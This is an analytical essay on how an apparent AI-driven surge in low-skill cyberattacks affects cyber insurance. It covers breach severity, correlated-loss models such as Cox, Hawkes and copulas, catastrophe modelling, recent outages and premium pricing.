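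No company faces an infinite loss, since it can't pay out much more than it owns. In loss data, an infinite average appears as a sample average that doesn't settle as more losses are added. With τ at 0.82, a sample ten times as large would typically have an average about 1.7 times as high, because it is more likely to contain a very large loss. Two insurers with identical customers could therefore report quite different average severities if one had 500 claims and the other had 5,000.

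Policy limits keep the insurer's expected payment finite. The expected payment on a breach is the sum of the chances that the loss exceeds each dollar amount from the retention to the retention plus the limit. Each chance is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed the limit. The table shows the average payment on claims in the top tenth of Verizon's distribution, assuming the 0.82 tail continues indefinitely. Its figures ignore the retention, which is small compared with such claims.

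| Policy limit | Average payment on a claim above $920,000 |
|---|---|
| $5 million | $2.7 million |
| $10 million | $3.7 million |
| $100 million | $7.7 million |
| $1 billion | $13.9 million |
| None | Infinite |

The sum is finite for any policy limit but grows as the limit rises, so the result depends heavily on the limit. The policyholder bears any loss above it.

Estimates differ on how much of the loss exceeds insurance cover. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports the broker Willis's finding that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data breach losses, from a study of 5,500 claims in 95 countries. Carrier Management (2025) reports another study in which payouts covered 69% of the total cost of incidents at small and mid-sized firms and 27% at large ones. Both findings can be right, because typical losses fit within a policy, while the largest losses have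 the most effect on the share of total cost covered.

Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports that Cyberwrite, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims figures and found losses up to 140 times the top benchmark. Well-documented incidents are mostly disasters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how common such losses are. It does support Verizon's own warning to treat its figures as a minimum. Only about 0.7% of the claims in Verizon's data reached the policy limit, but for those claims the recorded loss is furthest from the real one.

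Low-skill breaches are probably less likely than skilled ones to cause extreme losses. An invoice fraud, for example, can't take more than the value of the invoice. If so, a rise in low-skill breaches would add ordinary losses, while the extreme losses would still come from other breaches. This holds only if low-skill breaches don't develop into skilled ones.

### Whether low-skill breaches stay cheap

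Resilience's claims give a reason to doubt that low-skill attacks cause smaller losses. Low-skill attackers usually get in by deceiving an employee. Among Resilience's mostly large clients, incidents that began with someone being fooled by a message or a voice made up 21.7% of claims but 85.3% of losses in the first half of 2026, so they cost about four times as much as the average claim.

A low-skill breach can lead to a large loss because of what attackers do with the access afterwards. Extortion, mainly ransomware, made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims but 73% of its losses, and when Resilience reviewed recent extortion cases, it repeatedly found earlier infections with password-stealing software. A beginner with an AI tool can pass on the access gained this way, as some groups in Mandiant's cases did, to a buyer who may be far more skilled.

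These loss shares vary widely between half-years because one event can account for most of the losses in a period. Incidents at vendors made up 81.5% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% two years later. The 85.3% is therefore weak evidence of a trend, but the account of how a stolen password leads to an expensive extortion doesn't depend on that figure.

In the example, the fivefold rise adds 0.06 low-skill breaches a year. Each 1% of these that turns into a $1 million breach adds $564 to the expected loss, nearly a tenth of the original $5,900. If 5% did, the expected loss would rise 109% instead of 61%. If 25% did, the expected loss would quadruple, as the breach rate does. Nobody has published the share. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed flat, which suggests that the share was low in October, unless the intrusions that were sold on hadn't yet led to severe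 incidents.

Slow response also raises costs, even if the intruder never passes access to another attacker. Resilience cites an average of 29 minutes between a break-in and the intruder's first move to another system, down from 48 minutes in 2024, so a firm that waits days for a responder gives the intruder time to spread widely. Stopped work is often the largest part of the cost. Verizon found that business interruption appeared in about 10% of claims but made up 22% of the cost, and its median loss, around $90,000, was the highest of any kind. In 2024, business interruption's share of known losses reached 32%.

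Suppose a shortage of responders makes each skilled breach cost the example firm 20% more. Its expected loss becomes 0.075 × $60,000 plus 0.005 × $1.2 million, or $10,500, up 78% from the baseline. A 20% rise isn't extreme, because an outage about 60% longer than usual would cause it if interruption is 32% of the cost and is proportional to the days offline.

The same delay probably affects fraud. Coalition recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds for policyholders in 2025 and says that those who report a fraud sooner have better odds of getting the money back. If low-skill breaches also cost 20% more, the firm's expected loss is $11,400, up 93%. About a third of that increase comes from the higher cost per breach, which a count of attacks would not show.

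### When claims become rarer but dearer

Large American companies have had the opposite experience to the example firm. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average claim among Chubb's customers with $1 billion or more in revenue reached about $4.4 million in 2025, twice the 2024 figure and 586% above 2021. Their claim frequency fell by a third. *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (Coker, 2026) describes the same pattern among Chubb's large and mid-sized customers in the UK and Europe.

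Multiplying Chubb's frequencies by its severities gives the cost per policy, which is what an insurer has to cover.

| Chubb's customers, 2024 to 2025 | Claims per policy | Average claim | Cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, small | +15% | −34% | −24% |
| US, mid-sized | −13% | +23% | +6% |
| US, large | −34% | +100% | +31% |
| Europe and UK, small | +86% | +62% | +201% |
| Europe and UK, mid-sized | −24% | +34% | +2% |
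| Europe and UK, large | −24% | +98% | +50% |

In five of the six groups, the number of claims and the cost per policy moved in opposite directions, so a model that tracked only the number of claims would have predicted the wrong direction for cost. In the sixth group, it would have predicted the right direction but less than half of the increase.

Part of the rise in the average claim at large American firms could have occurred because better defences stopped only the cheap incidents, which would raise the average even if no incident became more expensive. But this can't explain the whole rise from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Even if every claim that disappeared had cost nothing, the average would have reached only $3.4 million.

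Chubb attributes higher losses to longer business interruptions and lawsuits. Some American privacy suits require the company to pay a fee for each claimant before anyone hears the case, and with 10,000 claimants those fees can exceed $10 million. The number of phishing emails a company receives doesn't affect a lawyer's decision to file such a suit.

Other insurers reported falling severity. Coalition's average claim from firms with more than $100 million in revenue fell 7% in 2025, to $268,000, and Allianz Commercial's severity fell by more than half in the first half of that year. Their customers and countries differ from Chubb's, but heavy tails alone could produce differences this large, because a few very large claims determine each insurer's average. One year of Chubb's data is weak evidence that severity will keep doubling.

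Severity needs its own forecast because a rise in severity can increase expected loss more than a rise in low-skill breaches. If the cost of the example firm's skilled breaches doubled, as the average claim did at Chubb's largest customers, its expected loss would reach $10,900 with no increase in attacks. That is more than the $9,500 it would reach if low-skill breaches rose fivefold and severity stayed the same.

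## Modelling breaches that hit many organisations at once

A shared cause of breaches hardly changes one firm's breach probability, as long as the firm's average rate stays the same. Suppose conditions that all firms share, such as a new criminal tool, raise every firm's breach rate in some years and lower it in others, with a standard deviation of half the mean. If this shared factor follows a gamma distribution, the firm's breach probability is 1.975% a year, compared with 1.980% when the rate never varies. After the fivefold rise in low-skill attacks, the two figures are 7.6% and 7.7%.

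An insurer can't. Ten thousand such firms should have 200 breaches a year between them. If the breaches are independent, the standard deviation is √200, or about 14. A shared factor moves all 10,000 rates together, and then

variance of the yearly count = μ + (cμ)²

where μ is the expected number of breaches and c is the shared factor's standard deviation divided by its mean. With μ = 200 and c = 0.5, the standard deviation is 101.

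| 10,000 example firms | Before the rise | After a fivefold rise in low-skill attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches per year | 200 | 800 |
| Standard deviation, independent | 14 | 28 |
| Standard deviation, shared factor | 101 | 401 |
| One-in-100 bad year, independent | about 235 | about 870 |
| One-in-100 bad year, shared factor | about 500 | about 2,000 |

The rise in attacks halves the independent noise relative to the average, from 7% to 3.5%, because chance differences between firms cancel out more when there are more breaches. The shared part stays at 50%. Selling more policies also reduces only the independent noise. An insurer with a shared factor this large has to hold enough money for 500 breaches instead of 235, or pay reinsurers or investors in catastrophe bonds to bear some of the loss.

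This factor would barely show in data on individual firms. A c of 0.5 gives a correlation of only about 0.005 between the breach counts of any two firms, but 10,000 firms make about 50 million pairs, so the small correlations add up across the total. After the fivefold rise, the correlation is about 0.02 even with the same c, because chance accounts for a smaller share of the variation in each firm's count. A rise in the measured correlation therefore doesn't prove that attacks have become more coordinated.

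### Idiosyncratic, systematic and systemic risk

Awiszus and colleagues divide cyber risk into three types, which need different mathematics. Idiosyncratic risk affects one policyholder independently of the others, as when a firm makes an internal error. Systematic risk comes from something many firms share, such as the same software, industry or region. Systemic risk, which includes worms and attacks through suppliers, comes from contagion, where one firm's trouble causes another's, or from attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

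Low-skill attacks can pose idiosyncratic, systematic or systemic risks. A fraudster who persuades one bookkeeper to change a supplier's bank details is an idiosyncratic risk. If thousands of beginners start using the same free tool in the same month, every firm's rate rises and the risk is systematic. If a fraudster uses a stolen mailbox to send convincing invoices to the victim's customers, the risk is systemic. A risk can also change type. For example, a flaw in common software is a systematic risk, but it becomes systemic if someone writes a worm that uses it.

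An insurer with enough customers can cover idiosyncratic risks, which hit customers independently, by charging the expected cost plus a margin. A hurricane hits many customers at once, but the insurer can limit its losses by not insuring too many houses on one coast. Awiszus and colleagues point out that firms sharing a cyber risk don't fall within any simple geographical boundary. For example, a dentist in Ohio and a shipping agent in Rotterdam may use the same email provider.

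### Common shocks

The simplest way to model shared risk is to make the breach rate random and give every firm the same draw. Statisticians call this a Cox process. For a given draw, breaches at different firms are independent, which keeps the calculation easy. The gamma factor in the table above is a one-year version. Awiszus and colleagues suggest that such factors could represent newly discovered ways to exploit common software, better security, or progress in attackers' tools, and AI fits the last of these fairly well.

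Uncertainty about the volume multiplier m is also a common shock, because the insurer will face roughly the same m across its portfolio. With the earlier weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on multipliers of 2, 5 and 20, the 10,000 firms would have 350, 800 or 3,050 breaches. The average is 1,250 and the standard deviation is about 1,060, or 84% of the average. Insuring more firms doesn't reduce that percentage. For an insurer writing policies now, not knowing m may be a bigger source of bad years than any single software flaw.

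To estimate c, a modeller needs claims from many periods. A larger portfolio can't replace them, because all the firms share one draw a year. If c is really 0.5 and the yearly factors roughly follow a bell curve, ten years of data would typically give a 95% range from about 0.34 to 0.91. Attackers in the oldest of those years would also have worked quite differently from today's. Monthly data give more observations, but the modeller has to know how long shocks last, since swings that cancel out within a year matter much less than ones that persist.

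The PRC list of US breaches gives some evidence on whether different kinds of breach rise and fall together. *Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) sorts 772 weeks of these breaches, from 2005 to 2019, into 20 categories using five sectors and four types, such as hacking and lost devices. The highest correlation between two categories over the whole period was 0.45, for hacking and accidental disclosure in medical organisations. That figure includes slow changes over the 15 years that raised or lowered several categories together. After the analysis adjusts for those changes, the average correlation between categories within a given week is only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on whether they share a sector or a type.

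An insurer that spread its policies across sectors would thus have been fairly well protected against bad weeks, but much less against bad years. However, the study records only whether a category had at least one breach in a week, so it can't detect a mass attack within a single category. A week with 50 hacked retailers looks the same as a week with one.

### Hawkes processes

In a Cox process, the rate changes for outside reasons. In a Hawkes process, each attack raises the rate of further attacks for a while:

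rate now = baseline + the fading effects of all past attacks

The main quantity is the average number of further attacks that one attack directly triggers. If it is 0.61, those 0.61 attacks trigger another 0.37, and so on, so each spontaneous attack leads to about 2.6 attacks in total, including itself. If it is 1 or more, the process can grow without limit.

In an early test on the PRC data, Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, fitted a Hawkes model in which a breach of one type or sector can make others more likely. They found that it captured the clustering of breaches and the interactions between groups. A delayed effect fitted better than the standard assumption that an attack's influence is strongest immediately and then fades. This seems reasonable for data breaches, since criminals may need time to use what they stole.

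Clustering can also come from a cause outside the process, such as a newly published software flaw. Two firms breached through the same flaw will look as if one infected the other. PRC's descriptions don't identify the flaw attackers used, so Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, turned to Hackmageddon, security specialist Paolo Passeri's public list of significant attacks. They fitted a standard Hawkes process to the 2,528 attacks of 2021, then added the publication dates of software flaws as outside shocks.

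| Flaws included in the model | Further attacks each attack triggers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Those linked to attacks on the Hackmageddon list | 0.58 |
| Those on the US government's list of exploited flaws | 0.56 |
| All published flaws above a minimum severity | 0.36 |

Accounting for newly published flaws removed nearly half of the apparent contagion. In the last version of the model, about 2.4 of the roughly seven attacks a day are spontaneous, 2.0 follow from newly published flaws and 2.5 follow from earlier attacks. In a simulated example where each attack triggered an average of 0.71 further attacks, leaving out the outside shocks gave an estimate of 1.04, which would wrongly imply that attacks grow without limit.

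Even 0.36 may be too high. In the standard version, half of an attack's direct effect fades within about 11 hours, but the list records only dates, so unrelated attacks logged on the same day could look like contagion. The list also depends on which attacks became public and which ones Passeri judged significant.

Whether breaches cluster through contagion or a shared cause affects how much capital an insurer needs. Over a long period, a Hawkes process multiplies the standard deviation for independent breaches by 1 ÷ (1 − n), where n is the average number of attacks each attack directly triggers. For the 10,000 firms, an n of 0.61 would raise the standard deviation from 14 to about 36, and 0.36 would raise it to 22. Both are far below the 101 from a shared factor, and both shrink relative to the average as attacks become more common. So clustering of the strength measured so far, which fades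 within days, is a much smaller problem for an annual budget than a shared factor that lasts all year.

Fitting a Hawkes process requires exact dates for hundreds or thousands of attacks, and separating contagion from shared causes also requires dates for the outside events. A different kind of model suits a single large outbreak. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) adapts epidemic models to follow a specific contagion over a limited time. Firms are susceptible, infected or recovered, and a firm's risk rises with the number already infected. Models of this kind need an estimate of how quickly the infection passes between firms, which can only be guessed for a worm that doesn't exist yet.

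### Copulas

A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. A modeller can estimate the yearly losses of retail customers and of hospitals separately, then choose a copula to specify how the two are statistically related.

The choice of copula matters most in the worst years. Suppose retail and hospitals each have a bad year once in 100 years, with a correlation of 0.5 between their underlying scores. If they were independent, their bad years would coincide once in 10,000 years. With a Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve, this happens about once in 780 years. With a t-copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes extremes coincide more often, it happens about once in 350 years. Both copulas use the same correlation and the same losses for each sector.

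Choosing between these copulas from data would require several joint bad years, and therefore centuries of stable records, so in practice modellers rely on judgement. Awiszus and colleagues cite researchers who have linked firms with t-copulas and modelled data breaches with "vine" copulas, which build a complicated dependence out of pairs. They note that copulas can represent any fixed pattern of dependence, but impose it without modelling its cause. This is a drawback for estimating the effect of AI, because the modeller can only raise the correlation by hand. With a common shock, the modeller can at least ask how much a new tool would change everyone's rate.

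### How catastrophe models work

CyberCube, Moody's and other firms sell catastrophe models to insurers. The method comes from modelling natural disasters, where no insurer's records go back far enough to include the worst hurricane. A cyber model starts with a list of possible events, such as a long failure at a cloud provider, and a yearly frequency for each. It then estimates each event's footprint, meaning which policyholders it would reach, from data on the technology they use. It estimates severity from how long the disruption lasts, what it costs and what each policy covers. Finally, it simulates many thousands of years and ranks them by loss, so the insurer can read off the loss in, say, the worst 1% of years.

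Suppose 70% of the 10,000 firms use the same software, which is about the share of websites that run on the programming language PHP (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Suppose also that once in 20 years, attackers exploit a flaw in that software on a large scale and breach 5% of the firms that use it. That adds 350 breaches to the usual 200. The table shows what happens if AI makes such events more frequent or makes each one reach more firms.

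| Assumption | Breaches per event | Average added per year | Breaches in a year with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years, 5% of exposed firms | 350 | 17.5 | 550 |
| Once in 5 years, 5% | 350 | 70 | 550 |
| Once in 20 years, 15% | 1,050 | 52.5 | 1,250 |
| Once in 5 years, 15% | 1,050 | 210 | 1,250 |

More frequent events quadruple the average cost but don't change the cost of a typical year with an event. A larger footprint raises the average by less but more than doubles the cost of a bad year. A larger footprint would affect a reinsurer that pays only above 600 breaches every time an event happened, but more frequent events would hardly affect it, because two would fall in the same year only about 2% of the time.

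Modellers can therefore represent AI as a change in frequency, footprint or severity, and should say which. Faster discovery of flaws raises frequency. Faster exploitation enlarges the footprint, because more firms are still unpatched when attackers arrive. A shortage of responders raises severity, because each breach costs more. CyberCube's "High" setting changes the frequency.

The percentages and frequencies in the table are invented. Commercial models also depend on judgement for them, though it is better informed. Data on which firms use which software are closer to measurement. The figures vendors publish after real events are somewhere in between, because they come from running a model on an event whose cause and length are known.

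### What real events have cost

Most of the recent events that hit thousands of firms at once were accidents rather than attacks, so they don't count as breaches here. They still lead to claims on the same insurance policies as breaches do, and they show how far shared suppliers can spread a loss.

| Event | Cause | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty software update | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
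| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Two automated systems changed the same data at once | $38 million to $581 million |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Fault introduced during a network upgrade | Under $100 million to $700 million |

The CrowdStrike range comes from CyberCube, which put the insured loss at roughly 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single insured loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance, but still far smaller than the extreme scenarios in its models. Both statements are probably right, which would mean that the extreme scenarios, the ones that matter most to a reinsurer, are much larger than any loss insurers have paid for.

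The Casualty Actuarial Society cites CyberCube's estimate that the Amazon failure affected more than 70,000 organisations. The insured loss averages between about $540 and $8,300 per organisation, far below the example firm's $60,000 loss from a low-skill breach. Many of the 70,000 may have had no cover. Even so, an event can affect many firms and cost an insurer fairly little.

Policy terms explain much of this. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that severe disruption lasted about 18 hours, and that policies covering a supplier's failure commonly pay only after the first 8 to 12 hours. That leaves 6 to 10 insured hours. If the severe disruption had lasted twice as long, 36 hours, there would have been 24 to 28 insured hours, about three to four times as many. Estimates of insured losses from rare, long outages are therefore very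 sensitive to the assumed length.

The estimates for the Microsoft outage also differ sevenfold. CyberCube thought the loss would most likely be under $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure $700 million. *Microsoft outage costs likely to stay with businesses* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that Morningstar DBRS kept its figure a week later and expected businesses to bear most of the cost themselves. Specialists disagreed this much about an event that had already happened, so an insurer should expect at least as much disagreement about future events.

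NotPetya is a better guide to how bad a deliberate attack can be. In June 2017 Russian military hackers spread it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wiped computers at companies around the world. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, which isn't comparable with the figures in the table because it includes uninsured losses. NotPetya combined a supplier attack with a worm, so it was systemic in the sense Awiszus and colleagues use, and it took a state's resources to build.

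### Does low-skill volume raise correlation?

None of these events came from low-skill attackers. One reason to expect more correlation from a low-skill surge is that many attackers may depend on the same few AI models. A new model, or a new way around a model's safeguards, would then improve all their attacks in the same month. A style of email that gets past one company's filter will also get past the same filter everywhere else. The shared dependence can also help defenders, because a provider that blocks a kind of misuse blocks it for everyone who uses its service, though not for attackers who run models on their own machines.

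A second reason is that AI finds the same flaws everywhere at once. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are the best test of this so far. Whittaker recounts that researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the team Calif, with help from AI, turned two flaws more than a decade old into working attacks. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Alspach (2026) reports a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. In a portfolio of 10,000 firms, perhaps 7,000 were exposed in the same week.

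The mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected didn't happen. The PHP Foundation and its partners had got fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October, and the flaws were hard to exploit. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. The first confirmed success described in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) came several days later, against a decoy system. The known victims include 24 firewalls. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) attributes those breaches to hackers linked to China.

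So the exposure was correlated, but so far the breaches mostly have not been. In the catastrophe model, the footprint was the feared 70% multiplied by a very small success rate. The few large hosts that link firms' risks also made it possible to protect many firms at once. But Whittaker thinks luck played a part, and many servers remain unpatched. If AI tools let unskilled attackers use such flaws as soon as they become public, the same exposure could produce far more breaches.

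Firms also share responders, so a shortage like October's makes their costs correlated even when their breaches are independent. *Joint Research initiative on Cyber Risk* (2022), from the French research centre CREST, warns that the response teams an insurer provides to its policyholders can run short in the same way.

However, the yearly number of breaches varies less when many small, uncoordinated attackers cause them than when a few large gangs do. If ten gangs cause most breaches, and each gang's yearly output varies by as much as its average, the total varies by about 32% for that reason alone. One arrest or successful new campaign changes the year's total. If a thousand independent newcomers cause the same number of breaches, the total varies by only 3%. But the ten largest ransomware groups' share of victims has recently been rising, so newcomers haven't yet made attacks less concentrated.

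The effect on the portfolio depends on which kind of attack has the larger shared factor. The table assumes that the shared factors of low-skill and skilled attacks are independent.

| Standard deviation as a share of expected breaches | Before | After a fivefold rise in low-skill attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill attacks share a factor of 0.5, skilled ones are independent | 38% | 47% |
| Low-skill attacks share a factor of 0.2, skilled ones share a factor of 1 | 30% | 20% |

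In the first case the surge makes the insurer's results vary more from year to year, and in the second it makes them vary less. The first seems closer to what happened in October 2026, when most of the response firms that Reuters surveyed saw increases. But Sophos and Huntress saw none, and a single month is weak evidence about variation between years.

The picture is slightly different when measured in money, because low-skill breaches cost little. Before the surge, the 10,000 firms' expected loss is $59 million. A one-in-100 year for low-skill attacks, with c at 0.5 and an average cost of $60,000, adds about $14 million, or 23%. After the surge, the expected loss is $95 million, and the same bad year adds about $68 million, or 72%. The risk of a bad year for low-skill attacks was minor next to a few very expensive skilled breaches, but it becomes major at the higher volume. If c were 0.2,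 the added loss would be much smaller.

An insurer can measure c sooner when claims are common. At 200 breaches a year, an average month has about 17, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 24%, which hides moderate shared swings. At 800 a year, an average month has about 67, and chance moves the count by about 12%. Comparing groups of customers can help identify the cause of a shared rise. Better attack tools are a likely reason if claims rise together among firms that have no software or supplier in common. If the rise is mainly among firms that run the same software, a flaw in that software is more likely, and the insurer can reduce the correlation by getting those customers to patch.

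## Whether insurers' prices have responded

Insurers recover both their average losses and the cost of surviving bad years through the premium. A simple version of the calculation is

premium = (expected claims + charge for bad years and profit) ÷ (1 − expenses as a share of premium)

The division accounts for brokers' commissions, salaries and other expenses, which are assumed to take up 30% of every dollar the customer pays.

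With a $25,000 retention, the insurer expects to pay $5,400 a year in claims for the example firm. If the insurer adds $1,730 for bad years and profit, the premium is $7,130 ÷ 0.7, or about $10,200. Expected claims are then 53% of the premium, the same as the average loss ratio for US cyber insurance in 2025.

A fivefold rise in low-skill breaches raises expected claims to $7,500 and also raises the charge for bad years. With the shared factor of 0.5 used earlier, an insurer covering 10,000 such firms would pay about $8 million above expected claims for low-skill breaches in a one-in-100 year before the rise, and about $40 million above expected claims after it. If the insurer holds capital against that year and investors want a 10% return on it, the charge rises from about $80 to $400 per policy. The new premium is about $13,600, a third higher than before.

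The middle estimate for October, 1.6 times as many low-skill breaches, would justify raising this firm's premium by only about 5%, because skilled breaches account for 90% of its expected claims.

### Rates and premium growth

Total premium is the rate (the price of a given amount of cover) multiplied by the amount of cover sold, so it can grow while rates fall. Claims Journal cites a forecast by the data company GlobalData that cyber premiums worldwide will rise 6.9% in 2026, to $16.6 billion, and 10% in 2027. If rates fall 4% in 2026, insurers would have to sell about 11% more cover for premiums to rise 6.9% that year.

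Estimates of US premium growth in 2025 range from nothing to nearly 11%:

- Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026) gives the rating agency Fitch's figure of nearly 11%, which Fitch attributes to more policies.
- NAIC's figure, which Hinton reports, is 3.5%, from $9.14 billion to $9.46 billion, including foreign insurers that sell into the US. For domestic insurers alone it is 5.3%.
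- The rating agency AM Best considers premium basically flat once it removes the block of business that Beazley moved to the US.

The 3.5% figure is probably the best guide to the size of the market, because it should include Beazley's business both before and after the move. None of these figures measures a change in price.

### From the 2021 rise to the long decline

Ransomware caused the last big price rise. Claims equalled 65.5% of US cyber premiums in 2021, and insurers responded by charging much more and refusing customers without good security. Claims fell to 44.6% of premiums in 2022 and 41.6% in 2023, according to Leader's Edge (2026). Maria Long, chief underwriting officer at Resilience, told the magazine that the high prices attracted a lot of new capital, which let brokers shop around for lower rates and broader cover.

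The loss ratio then rose to 48.7 in 2024 and 53 in 2025, but prices kept falling. NAIC calls this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", when cover was expensive and scarce. US cyber rates fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row.

Sources disagree about when cyber insurance prices began to fall. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the first negative premium changes in late 2022. Marsh's global index had its thirteenth straight quarterly fall in the third quarter of 2026, so its first was in the third quarter of 2023. In the US, eight straight quarterly falls up to early 2026 imply a start in the second quarter of 2024. But Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*, citing NAIC, puts the first fall, after seven years of rises, in the last quarter of 2024. Differences between customers may explain part of the gap, since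 Marsh's index leans towards large accounts, according to Insurance Journal's *Q4 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4%, in 6th Quarterly Decline* (2026).

Marsh measures each of the thirteen quarterly falls against the same quarter a year earlier, so a company that renews every autumn has had four price cuts, not thirteen. Marsh's global cyber rate fell 6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025), and 4% a year later, a combined fall of about 10%.

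The averages also combine countries where rates moved very differently. S&P Global reports that Marsh's US cyber rates were close to flat in the first quarter of 2026, while UK rates fell 7% on average and 12% for mid-sized companies.

### Have prices turned since October?

No published price index yet covers the surge. Marsh's latest figures, reported on 21 October in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026), cover only July to September. Marsh's figures for the last quarter of 2025 came out in early February 2026, so the first index to include October will probably appear in early 2027. Reports on the January renewals, when many insurers and reinsurers agree new contracts, should arrive at around the same time.

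US rates had been falling, but they levelled off in the third quarter, before the surge. A flat fourth quarter would therefore show little, while a clear rise would be a sign that insurers were reacting.

The best early evidence comes from Japan. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports that the insurer Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notices in October. Sompo, another large insurer, received 2.5 times its average for the previous year. Enquiries to Sompo about buying more cover also tripled, which would normally push prices up. But not every notice leads to a payout, and Tokio Marine still expects the year's losses to stay within its original plan. Japanese insurers have become choosier about which customers they accept, but they could do that without changing their rates.

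### How much room for error is left

If claims take 53 cents of each premium dollar and expenses take 30, insurers have 17 cents left for bad years and profit. The loss ratio after a change in costs and rates is

new loss ratio = 53 × (1 + change in claims costs) ÷ (1 + change in rates)

| Claims costs | Rates down 10% | Rates down 5% | Rates flat | Rates up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59 | 56 | 53 | 48 |
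| Up 10% | 65 | 61 | 58 | 53 |
| Up 25% | 74 | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Up 50% | 88 | 84 | 80 | 72 |

With expenses at 30% of premiums, the business loses money once the loss ratio passes 70%, ignoring any interest insurers earn on premiums before they pay claims. If premium rates stay flat, claims costs can rise by about a third (70 ÷ 53 = 1.32) before that happens.

The rises in fraud and severe breaches estimated from claims and incident counts could use up most of this room. The results below apply these rises to Coalition's cost per policy, using ransomware as a proxy for severe breaches and assuming rates stay flat.

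| Rise since 2025 | Fraud | Ransomware | Claims costs | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 times | No change | +4% | 55 |
| Middle | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | +29% | 69 |
| High | 1.5 times | 1.75 times | +56% | 83 |

If the middle case lasts a full year, it leaves insurers just short of a loss. If it lasts only three months, costs for the year rise about 7% and the loss ratio is 57. The full-year increases are much larger than the 5% calculated for the example firm because expensive ransomware breaches become more common too. Coalition's customers are mostly small, so the result may not apply to insurers of large companies.

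Some insurers had no margin left even in 2025. Hinton reports loss ratios of 88% at Berkshire Hathaway, 74% at QBE and 73% at At-Bay, but only 16% at Beazley. Beazley wrote $571 million of domestic insurers' $7.46 billion in premiums, so the average loss ratio without it would have been about 56%. Beazley's ratio may be low because the business it moved to the US brought in premiums before many claims had arrived.

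Insurers also can't correct a pricing mistake immediately, because most cyber policies last a year. A policy sold in September 2026 covers breaches until September 2027 at a price set before the surge. If renewals are spread evenly over the year and an insurer raises rates 10% on 1 January, its premium income for that year rises only about 5%.

### Why prices kept falling

Competition and plentiful capital are the most common explanation for falling cyber prices, and the evidence for them is strong. Commercial insurance prices overall fell 5% in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the 4% for cyber, and property insurance fell 10%. Marsh attributes the general decline to good results, cheap reinsurance and new entrants. If insurers had been cutting cyber prices because they thought the risk was falling, those prices should have fallen faster than prices for other insurance. New sellers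 were still entering the cyber market in the first quarter of 2026, when two agencies that underwrite on insurers' behalf and one syndicate started cyber portfolios from scratch, according to Insurance Times.

But competition doesn't stop prices from rising when claims get bad enough. Rates for casualty insurance, which covers liability for injuries and similar harm, rose 1% worldwide in the same quarter because of large American lawsuits. Cyber insurers also had two years of rising loss ratios, but they started out more profitable, so they could wait to raise prices.

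Better security among policyholders is another common explanation, and it fits the years up to 2023. Insurers' demands after 2021 probably prevented claims, as the fall in claims among Chubb's small American customers suggests. IMA's *Cyber Market Update* (2026) attributes low prices to both competition and better security, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* adds that insurers have been dropping or repricing their worst customers.

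Better security explains the recent price cuts less well than the earlier ones. If US rates fell 5% in each of 2024 and 2025, which is a rough guess, those cuts alone would have raised the loss ratio from 41.6% to about 46%. It reached 53%, so claims costs for the same amount of cover must have risen by about 15%. Some of that rise could come from broader cover rather than more risk, but better security can't justify a price cut while claims costs are rising.

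The rise in the loss ratio was mainly in primary policies, which pay first once a loss exceeds the retention. Their ratio rose about eight points to 57%. The ratio for excess policies, which pay only after a primary policy reaches its limit, fell slightly to 52%. The ratio for endorsements rose from 10.2% to 19.1%. More frequent ordinary breaches would produce this pattern, because few of them would reach an excess policy. More claims of a few million dollars each would also produce it if they stayed within the primary limits, and NAIC points to Chubb's average claim of $4.4 million for the largest companies.

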